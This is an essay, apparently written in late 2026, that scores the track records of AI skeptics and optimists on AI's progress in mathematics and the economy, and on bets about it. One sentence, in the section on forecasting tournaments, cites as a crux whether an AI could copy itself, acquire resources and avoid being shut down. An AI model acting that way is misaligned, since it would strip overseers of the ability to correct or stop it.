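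His odds had gone from at most 1 to 3 to better than even, so he treated the evidence of those eleven months as at least three times as likely if AI was on course for such papers as if it was not. He made this change three months before the unit distance disproof, and nobody has formally settled the bet. He could still win because of the condition about cost. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* gives an estimate of about $22 million for the retail price of the computing behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which is more than nearly all mathematicians would cost. But the price of getting a given result from AI has tended to fall quickly, and the bet has more than three years to run.

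### Descriptions that went out of date

Some statements that now look foolish described the present rather than predicting the future. Someone who wrote in March 2026 that public AI models could prove only minor theorems described the evidence correctly, despite what happened in May. It is unfair to count that statement as a failed prediction, but also a mistake to quote it in December as if it were still true.

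These descriptions have gone out of date quickly. In July 2025 a mathematician was joking to audiences that AI was about as good as Terence Tao at twelve, who had won Olympiad medals by that age, and that people should start to worry when it was as good as Tao at sixteen. He repeated the joke in *Calabi-Yau at 50* in November 2026 and called it outdated.

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) shows how a description and a forecast can get mixed up. It ranked AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", but granted that they were producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers. It argued that AI's successes so far were either counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, or applications of a known technique where no expert had thought to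 use it, as in the unit distance disproof. It added that nobody had seen an AI build a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

The essay's account of the results up to August was mostly fair, though some parts held up longer than others. The Navier–Stokes solution came within weeks and was much longer and harder than any result in the essay, but it can still be counted as a counterexample because it shows that a smooth flow can break down. So can the Poincaré result of December. The October release fits the scheme less well because it included long proofs that major conjectures are true. Dana Moshkovitz saw a new code at the center of the Unique Games proof, which is more than a known technique in an unexpected place. It is still debatable whether AI has built a new theory, so the essay's most careful claim has not been refuted.

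The overall ranking has not held up. Even in August, it depended on treating theory-building as the main measure of a mathematician. Most experienced mathematicians rarely build a major theory, and they spend much of their time on the kinds of work at which the essay said AI was very strong. In October, AI answered hundreds of questions that specialists had left open, and after that "nowhere near" could no longer be defended as a description of the gap.

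The essay did warn that its distinction "may not survive for very long", and guessed that AI would become capable of the missing kind of creativity "sooner rather than later". Readers who remembered this would have been prepared for what happened in the autumn. But "sooner rather than later" could mean anything from a few months to a decade or more, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the guess.

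## How the best-known skeptics and optimists have scored

The most famous commentators on AI rarely give probabilities for their predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. People instead judge them by quotations, usually ones their opponents chose.

### Rules for scoring

Whether a prediction counts as wrong can depend on its exact words and date. Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter, with a reported 80,000 subscribers, arguing that AI is a bubble. A Reddit user listed among his failures a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), checked the original and found that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money.

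Luu didn't count this as a success either, because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other. Claims that are almost certain to come true distort a score. Suppose a commentator is 99% sure of ten things that don't happen. His Brier score is 0.98, close to the worst possible. If he also makes ninety predictions that are practically certain to come true, his average falls to about 0.10, which looks excellent. A scorer should also leave out claims that nobody can check, such as the claim that AI will never truly think.

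A commentator's score has to include the predictions that came true. Suppose one commentator is wrong 20% of the time and another 60% of the time, and each has made hundreds of claims. A critic could find ten embarrassing quotations in either record, so a list of ten failures is about equally likely for both commentators and doesn't help distinguish them. If the critic had drawn ten claims at random and found eight failures, that result would be more than a thousand times as likely with the second commentator. Ben Garfinkel conceded a version of this point about *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, his post criticizing the forecasting record of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He acknowledged that how he had found his examples affected how much they should count, and that the post hadn't explained how he found them.

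A high hit rate can also be misleading. In a 2022 review of futurists, Luu scored the economist Bryan Caplan at 100% and the software engineer Steve Yegge at 50%. But Caplan mostly bet against other people's wild predictions, while Yegge had given a generally accurate picture of where technology was going. One useful comparison is how well someone would have done by assuming that the recent trend would continue. Grading the reasoning separately also helps, since people can be right by luck or wrong despite having had good reasons at the time.

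### Dreyfus and Lighthill

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI kept succeeding quickly on simple problems and then stalling. He noted that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him at chess. His opponents treated the game as a refutation, although he had fairly described the programs of 1965.

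His real mistake about chess was underrating search. He thought strong players notice promising parts of the board without examining every line of play, and that the number of possibilities would overwhelm a program that couldn't do the same. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and beat the world champion.

Hubert Dreyfus's argument in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* has held up better than the claim in its title. He argued that everyday competence depends on bodily skills and background knowledge that people can't write down as facts and rules. Researchers spent decades trying to write them down and never got a program with ordinary common sense that way. Some later researchers learned from Dreyfus directly. In the 1980s, Philip Agre and David Chapman used similar ideas to design programs that responded to their surroundings instead of planning everything in advance.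 Terry Winograd, whose language program Dreyfus had criticized, went on to teach computer science students at Stanford about Heidegger, one of Dreyfus's main influences.

Today's language models also learn from examples instead of following written rules, though their designers didn't get this idea from Dreyfus. He was more sympathetic to neural networks than to rule-based programs, but in the book's 1992 edition he still doubted that a network without a body and human needs would generalize the way people do. That doubt has held up much worse, because language models have no bodies yet generalize well enough to settle open problems in many branches of mathematics.

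The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in a report published in 1973. He approved of using computers to automate particular industrial tasks and to study the brain. He was scathing about work meant to connect the two, such as general-purpose robots, and blamed its failures on a "combinatorial explosion". For example, a planner with ten options at each step has 10²⁰ possible 20-step plans, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail completely on a real one.

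Lighthill's report was a fair account of AI in 1973. He also expected general-purpose work to fade over the next 25 years while the rest merged with neighboring subjects. By 1998 that looked roughly right, since AI's successes were mostly specialized. But the report led Britain to cut funding for AI research at most of its universities, which may have helped the forecast come true. Anyone who took the forecast as a permanent verdict on general-purpose systems was wrong.

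### Marcus, Chomsky and LeCun

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. In the essay, he wrote only that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, *may* be approaching diminishing returns, and he gave no date. But readers who took the title literally would have been badly misled, and would have predicted much better by extending the trend. GPT-4 came out a year later, and deep learning produced the systems that proved the theorems of 2026.

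Marcus deserves some credit for his proposed remedy of combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. A language model that uses Lean to check its proofs is one such combination. The credit is limited because the network still has to find the proofs.

Marcus has done better when he has bet on dates. After Elon Musk predicted human-level AI by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against him in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* scored a similar statement by Musk as mostly false, though it added that AI's uneven abilities make this hard to judge. On 31 August 2026, Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk is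 on a prediction rampage* that this was much the same prediction with a later date. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars both times and got no reply.

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% confident to expect to come out ahead, while Marcus needs only a 9% chance of being right, so accepting the bet revealed very little about what Marcus believed. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that more than two of the achievements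 Marcus had proposed as tests would happen before 2030, so he could well win the bet and still be wrong about AI progress more broadly.

Marcus had also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. In September 2026 he put the number AI had solved at "approximately zero". By that count his prediction was easily correct, but the count was his own. One of the tasks is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and by the end of 2026 AI had done this for Fermat's Last Theorem and much else. A strict judge might object that this doesn't show AI can do it for arbitrary proofs, but I expect most judges would count the task as done, or very nearly done.

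The linguist Noam Chomsky made broader claims, and more of them have failed. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a March 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT can't explain anything or tell the possible from the impossible. They suggested that such a program might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to people. Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT and posted its correct interpretations. They also wrote that these programs learn languages that are impossible for humans just as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small models on English and on scrambled versions of it with unnatural rules, and the models learned English more easily. These results don't settle whether Chomsky is right that language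 models reveal little about how children learn to speak.

Some skeptics understand the technology well, including Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. In a January 2022 interview, he said that no model trained on text alone, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about situations like this. LeCun can reply that a correct answer doesn't prove the model understands physics, but that shifts the argument from capability to understanding.

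He also had a mathematical argument. A language model writes its answer in small pieces. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n pieces is right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 pieces is right about once in 22,000 attempts. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the model can never recover from a mistake. Current models reread their work, notice errors and start again. At about 500 pieces a page, a model would need to go wrong less than once in 120,000 pieces to have an even chance of getting a 166-page proof like the Navier–Stokes one right under this formula, so it is much more plausible that the model corrected its mistakes.

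LeCun's doubts look better supported when it comes to physical work. Marcus quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says that no humanoid robot in use is anywhere near 1% as productive as a person.

### Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

Luu wanted a fairer sample than the Reddit user's list, so he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without favoring right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped predictions that nobody could test or that were nearly bound to come true, and sometimes rejected ChatGPT's reading where it would have made Zitron wrong. These are some of the claims that he and others have checked:

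| Zitron's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
| Google's forecast of 500 million Gemini users by year's end was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job | Gemini reached 750 million |
| Cursor, an AI coding company, would sell at a fire-sale price, with $10 billion implausible | It sold for $60 billion in 2026 |
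| The AI bubble would pop by the second quarter of 2026 | It had not |
| Generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing" (summer 2024) | It improved faster over the next two years than over the previous two |

The Cursor and bubble predictions appear in the audit extracts in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). The last row comes from Kelsey Piper's article *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (The Argument, 2026).

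Luu criticizes Zitron's reasoning even more harshly than his results. Zitron relied on an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, when he could have looked at Meta's own figures for users, revenue and profit. He also argued that Google was desperate enough to push AI into everything, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that Google could never find 500 million users for it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that a spreadsheet behind Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's revenue counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months as one.

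Zitron expected AI to stall in 2024 because he thought its error rate was as low as it would get and the companies were running out of text to train on. Luu thought both reasons were doubtful even then. A program can run a model's code and send it back to be fixed until the tests pass, and companies can generate new training material.

Luu acknowledges several limits of his audit. He thinks it almost certainly contains multiple errors, and he has already corrected one, about which GPT model Zitron meant. He would have preferred several people to score the predictions independently. He is also openly contemptuous of Zitron, and he knew whose predictions he was marking. He doesn't work for an AI company or a supplier, but he owns index funds and some early-stage investments. An exact success rate from the audit would deserve little weight. The finding that Zitron is badly overconfident is much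 more reliable, because a person who calls a forecast grounds for firing someone should almost never be wrong about it.

Zitron does not appear to have published a reply. His defenders told Luu that he had ignored other points, that Zitron had never made the claims, or that Zitron was only early. Being early could defend a prediction about a crash, but not a claim about the past, such as Zitron's statement in January 2026 that models had "the same efficacy" as a year before. In an IT Brew interview, *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, he said that models could do basically the same things as a year earlier but allowed that they might be better at coding.

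The financial case is still unresolved. In *AI Bubble 2027* (2025), Zitron defined the bursting of the bubble as a series of events that leads big technology companies to pull away from AI, and said he was hesitant to give dates. He has also published evidence against his own case, drawn from audited OpenAI accounts that someone leaked to him and that he shared with the *Financial Times* to confirm they were real. According to *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, the accounts show that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $7.5 billion serving its customers, for a gross margin of 43%, up from 28% in 2024. So OpenAI was not losing money on every customer, as Zitron's readers might have supposed, but the margin excludes most of its spending, including research.

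Piper describes a better argument Zitron could have made. Epoch AI found that OpenAI earned money by serving GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before a newer model replaced it. A company that keeps doing this can go bankrupt even with a very capable product, happy customers and a good margin. Piper thinks Zitron can't use this argument because he has already dismissed the companies' figures as fraudulent.

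### Kurzweil, Hinton and driverless cars

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true, based on a count of 115 correct out of 147, plus 12 "essentially correct". Luu scored the list of predictions cited in support of the claim at 7%.

The gap is so large partly because the scorers had different standards. *Assessing Kurzweil* called him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", and argued that even 30% would be much better than chance because his predictions weren't simple yes-or-no questions. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* objects to how Luu judges track records. So 7% may be too harsh, but no outside scorer here gave him anything close to 86%.

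Luu's criticism of Kurzweil's method is more useful than the percentage. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would add more than a year annually within a decade. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.3 years per year worldwide, largely because poorer countries were catching up, and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from about 2011 to 2029. His 2002 bet that a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029 now looks like a good one.

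In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. If he meant only the analysis of images, his prediction held up fairly well. In 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a Google system had beaten all six radiologists in a test of reading mammograms. But radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and perform procedures, and hospitals have kept hiring them. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Either way, his advice was bad, because a hospital that had followed it would now be short of radiologists.

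Promises about driverless cars overestimated what the cars could do as well as how widely they would be used. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would "for sure" have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020. Waymo, which publicized its forecasts less, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week by November 2026, according to *Fortune*. Skeptics in 2019 were right that driverless cars would take much longer than promised, but wrong if they said the cars would never arrive.

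Some optimists also made wrong predictions about AI research itself. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so his prediction earned a Brier score of 0.36. Another OpenAI model did settle the Navier–Stokes problem about eight months after the deadline. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his project would produce artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025, but it didn't.

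### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. He expected chatbots to become popular, companies to spend heavily on models that handle both pictures and text, and programmers to chain calls to these models to do longer tasks. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that Kokotajlo's story has held up surprisingly well.

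Kokotajlo's forecast underestimated some developments and overestimated others. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was playing at about that level in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political zones, which has happened much less than he predicted.

A scenario is harder to score than a list of probabilities, because a generous reader can count a vague resemblance as a success. Many people also wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and we remember Kokotajlo's piece because it turned out well, just as we remember embarrassing quotations because they turned out badly. Still, Kokotajlo wrote down specific events year by year, and got the main development right when most forecasters expected much less. He mostly took the existing trend toward larger models seriously and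 worked out what people would do with them, whereas Kurzweil exaggerated trends before extending them.

### What the skeptics got right

Skeptics have been most accurate in predicting that AI's use and economic effect would lag behind its abilities. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. About a quarter of US businesses were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026, although AI had by then settled several of the best-known problems in mathematics. Marcus also points to discouraging estimates of US productivity growth from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

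But the AI companies' revenue has grown faster than even people who follow AI closely expected. At the end of 2025, the combined revenue of three leading companies was nearly twice what AI Digest's forecasters had predicted. OpenAI's revenue alone was at an annual rate of about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, *Fortune* reported, although that figure had barely changed in two months. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0* (2026), Zitron complains that the whole industry's revenue had "barely reached $100 billion" in 2026. He cites this as evidence that hardly anyone finds the product useful, but that much revenue suggests that many customers do.

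The reported revenue and productivity figures can both be accurate, because revenue measures what customers pay, not what they gain. Much of the spending is on coding, where AI is particularly good. Piper estimates that US companies pay software engineers and testers about $250 billion a year, so AI companies can earn a great deal from coding without much visible effect on the economy as a whole. Some of the spending may also be waste. Zitron says companies have begun to cap their AI budgets, and a reader Tsai quotes thinks managers often push AI on their staff without understanding how useful it is.

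Skeptics may yet be right about a crash. The newsletter Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* disagreed with Zitron on most things but called a crash "highly likely", because OpenAI was seeking a valuation about 40 times its annual revenue. No crash had come by early December 2026, but in the third quarter OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, according to The Next Web. Luu points out that even if OpenAI failed, the models would still exist, and the main change would be who made money from them.

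### Accepting the progress and doubting the speed

Many self-described skeptics never denied what AI can do. In *11th December 2024*, Willison (2024) counted at least nine groups in Riley's account of AI skepticism. He agreed that he belongs among the "technical" skeptics, who think both AI's abilities and its limits are worth understanding.

The philosopher Dan Williams defends "responsible skepticism." He accepts that AI is improving rapidly, and he doesn't assume that human abilities depend on anything a machine couldn't reproduce. But he doubts three claims that he calls the superintelligence perspective: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far better than people at almost every mental task, and that those systems will transform the world very fast.

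One of his reasons is that extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history should start with a low probability. This is sound, but that probability has to rise with the evidence, and Williams lists a good deal of it. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, used to double about every seven months but has doubled every three to four months since 2024. METR also found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks nearly twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI itself.

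Williams thinks none of the arguments for skepticism is decisive. He says they show, at most, that progress will be slower, more uneven and less dramatic than believers expect. He thinks believers are right about the direction of progress, and that people making collective decisions should take seriously the chance that believers are also right about its speed.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar position by studying how institutions adopt technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on people and organizations than on those abilities, because companies, courts and hospitals take time to change how they work. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't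 assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

The slow growth in business use fits their view, and so does the contrast between AI's success in mathematics and its uneven record elsewhere. The rapid growth in revenue fits it less well, though organizations can spend more on AI long before they learn to use it properly. Their view would be hard to defend if companies began to reorganize around AI within months of each new model, or if AI became as good at open-ended work as it is at proofs. Williams's doubts would be hard to defend if the progress METR measures kept accelerating for several more years. The results of 2026 contradict the claim that AI can't do mathematics, but they don't contradict either of these positions.

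## Who changed their minds, and what changed them

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist who bets against other people's wild predictions, bet against AI. By that April he had won all 23 of his bets that had come due. ChatGPT had scored a D on a midterm from his labor economics course, and he thought the excitement about it looked like "mass hysteria", since by his estimate at least 95% of new technologies are greatly overhyped. Under the terms in his *AI Bet!*, he would pay $500 to Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, if by the end of January 2029 an AI could get an A on at least five of Caplan's six latest midterms. Otherwise Barnett would lose $500.

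GPT-4 came out in March, and one of Caplan's readers gave it the same exam. It scored 73 out of 100, an A, which would have been the fourth-best mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B in three years. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He didn't concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He had bet at even odds, so he had presumably thought he was at least 50% likely to win. To drop from 50% to even 15%, he must have thought the result was at least five times as likely if he was going to lose the bet as if he was going to win.

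Caplan's one excuse was that GPT-4 might have trained on his blog post about the exam. If so, it should have done worse on questions he had never put online. He gave it the midterm for a brand-new course, and it got the top mark, 74 out of 90, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. He then dropped the excuse. In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he said he had rethought his view of AI and expected larger economic effects sooner. But he had previously expected very little effect, so even ten times as much might not be huge.

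Caplan handled the evidence very well, but his exams were a rough measure of what GPT-4 could do. On the first exam, GPT-4 got full marks for explaining what two economists had argued in print, but 3 out of 10 on a question that needed basic supply and demand. That spring, an economist at the University of Rochester reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* that it scored 4 out of 90 on his questions. Someone who saw only the Rochester result could reasonably have remained a skeptic.

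### Hofstadter, Aaronson and Gowers

Douglas Hofstadter had believed for most of his life that computers were hundreds of years from anything like a human mind. In Kim's 2023 interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he traced this belief to learning to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program. Making such rigid machines behave fluidly seemed almost infinitely far off. Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate, answered difficult questions and wrote poetry. He told Kim that his "whole intellectual edifice" was collapsing. He was judging machines by the standard he had set in 1979, which included literature.

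He also said he would never have expected deep thought from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. (The process isn't entirely one-way, because a language model feeds each word it writes back in before choosing the next.) He still noticed failures, such as a recent ChatGPT proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n is 1. But he thought such nonsense was becoming rarer.

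Hofstadter hated his new conclusion and said it depressed him, so wishful thinking can't explain why he changed his mind. But fear may have made him overcorrect. When he tried to estimate how soon AI would eclipse humanity, he said part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

The change was also less sudden than it looked. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* notes that Hofstadter had been expressing similar worries in private since at least 2014, while others were citing his public criticisms of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Changing his mind did not make him trust the machines. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him calling it "a deep mistake" to treat them as reliable authorities about the world.

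In September 2026, Scott Aaronson wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization in their lifetimes, and that "you and I were wrong about it". He was persuaded by a decade of evidence, from the Go program AlphaGo to that month's Navier–Stokes result. He didn't explain why he had been wrong, but said he would ask himself about it every day. He called accepting AI's power after it had solved such problems the "epistemic bare minimum", and compared it to accepting Jesus after the Second Coming.

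Aaronson's evidence supports some of his conclusions much better than others. A machine settling a Millennium Prize Problem is very strong evidence that AI can do mathematics, and decent evidence that AI will be one of the most important issues of the century. It is much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's best-known claim, that AI will probably kill everyone.

Timothy Gowers had far less to revise, since he had expected for decades that computers would eventually do research. He was mainly surprised by the timing. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) described making "a fairly large revision" after the model produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him. He said that AI's early successes on Erdős problems, many of them literature searches, had been easy to laugh off.

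### People who became more skeptical, and people who moved twice

Some people have moved in the other direction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and expects a great deal from AI in the long run, wrote in 2025 that he now expected progress to take longer. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools for his podcast with language models. The models were often good at a task but didn't improve with practice as an employee would, and he saw no easy way to give them that ability. Other people can check for this specific limitation, and Patel will have to reconsider if a model starts learning on the job.

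*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) shows that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic pushed back their dates for artificial general intelligence during 2025. In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again. This change of direction is some evidence that they were responding to events, since people who only ever revise in one direction may be leaving out evidence against it. But they could also have changed direction by overreacting to each piece of news.

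Barnett had changed his mind before he bet against Caplan. In April 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu were skeptics. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones, including 90% on the MATH benchmark, an Olympiad gold medal and a robot that could reliably wash dishes. They bet at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of them by the start of 2026. By November 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Besiroglu later bet on AI progress against Daniel Litt, who now expects to lose.

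*Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes the losing side as saying that their timelines had been too long and they hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. If they had extended the existing trends, they would have seen that they were likely to lose unless progress slowed a lot. A retrospective beneath the original offer called it a very bad bet even for someone with medium or long timelines. So the loss was only partly evidence about AI, because they had also picked poor milestones.

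### What four months of argument did

These people volunteered their stories, and people who refused to change their minds have less reason to write about it. Surveying the same people with the same questions over time gives a more representative picture.

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament deliberated in four stages over four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The tournament's main report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), found that few of them changed their minds. At the end, the median superforecaster still gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

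The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other. One of the best cruxes that could be settled by 2030 was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

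The collaboration doesn't show that skeptics of AI capability can't be persuaded, because both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen then. An exam can quickly show that a machine can do economics, but not whether it will cause a catastrophe decades later.

When the institute asked about AI's importance instead, people changed their forecasts more, though still not by much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panelists predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters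 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. They had more reason to move, since they had underestimated AI progress more badly in the 2022 tournament. But individual forecasts moved in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one point, and the other 74% stayed within a point of their earlier forecast.

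The same report gives median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, but it includes no earlier forecasts from the panel, so it can't show how far their timelines moved. The forecasts were also indirect, because panelists predicted when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, assuming that they did so before 2100. The institute had previously revised its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error in how it presented another question about the panel's future judgment.

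AI had nearly reached the level in one of the panel's short-term forecasts before the survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert and superforecaster expected that task length to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The survey closed three days later, months before AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, so it can't show how people responded to the most dramatic results of the year.

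### Deciding beforehand what would count

A result is harder to explain away if people say in advance what it would mean. Epoch AI (2025) warned before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad that a gold medal might reveal little, because an AI could win one through long calculations. It said a creative solution would be more interesting, as would a language model solving the third or sixth problem, which are usually the hardest. It gave a 5% chance that a language model would do either.

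The language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the first five problems, including the third, so the event given a 5% chance happened. Epoch AI had said that this would show, at a minimum, a leap forward in writing proofs. Anyone who had accepted that standard had to revise their view of AI's proof-writing, but could still reserve judgment on its creativity. The method works less well for creativity, because someone has to judge whether a solution is creative after seeing it.

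Writing down a standard doesn't force anyone to follow it. When their forecasts failed, the political experts Philip Tetlock studied typically changed their minds much less than their own earlier answers required. But because Tetlock had those answers in writing, he could measure how far each expert fell short.

### Bets and judges

People who bet lose money if they are wrong, but the result can depend on a technicality. Caplan's perfect record included a bet with the writer Mark Steyn about whether a country would leave the European Union before 2020. In *Steyn on Our EU Bet*, Caplan quotes Steyn accepting that Britain had not "officially withdrawn" by the deadline. Caplan won fairly, but Britain left on 31 January 2020, so anyone who took his win as evidence that it would stay would have been wrong.

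Too many conditions can also spoil a bet. The writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet that the US economy would still look normal in February 2029. He wins only if every condition holds, including that no occupational category loses half its jobs. Kling points out in *AI and the Economy* that deBoer would lose the whole bet if a tiny category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Ten independent conditions that are each 95% likely to hold will all hold only 60% of the time. Kling gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but says this doesn't mean he shares deBoer's skepticism.

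For a bet to test two views, its odds must also fall between the probabilities each side assigns. Barnett and Besiroglu were answering a post that gave more than a 30% chance of being within three to seven years of extremely dangerous AI. They offered even odds on their milestones for 2026, so the bet was worth taking only for someone who thought the milestones more than 50% likely. One reader objected that someone could agree with the post and still sensibly decline. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of dangerous AI, so anyone who believed the post should have thought them much more likely than 30%.

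Bets about the end of the world also have the problem that the winner may not be alive to collect. Caplan solved this in another bet by paying Yudkowsky in advance. If humanity survives until 2030, Yudkowsky has to repay the money plus winnings.

An independent judge matters too, because people who bet tend to judge the results in their own favor. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a skeptical commenter $100 that by June 2025 an AI could draw at least three of five complicated scenes correctly, with ten attempts at each. One scene was an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won. His readers objected, and a team of professional evaluators decided that the AI had drawn only one scene correctly. In January 2024 they decided that the best model had drawn two correctly.

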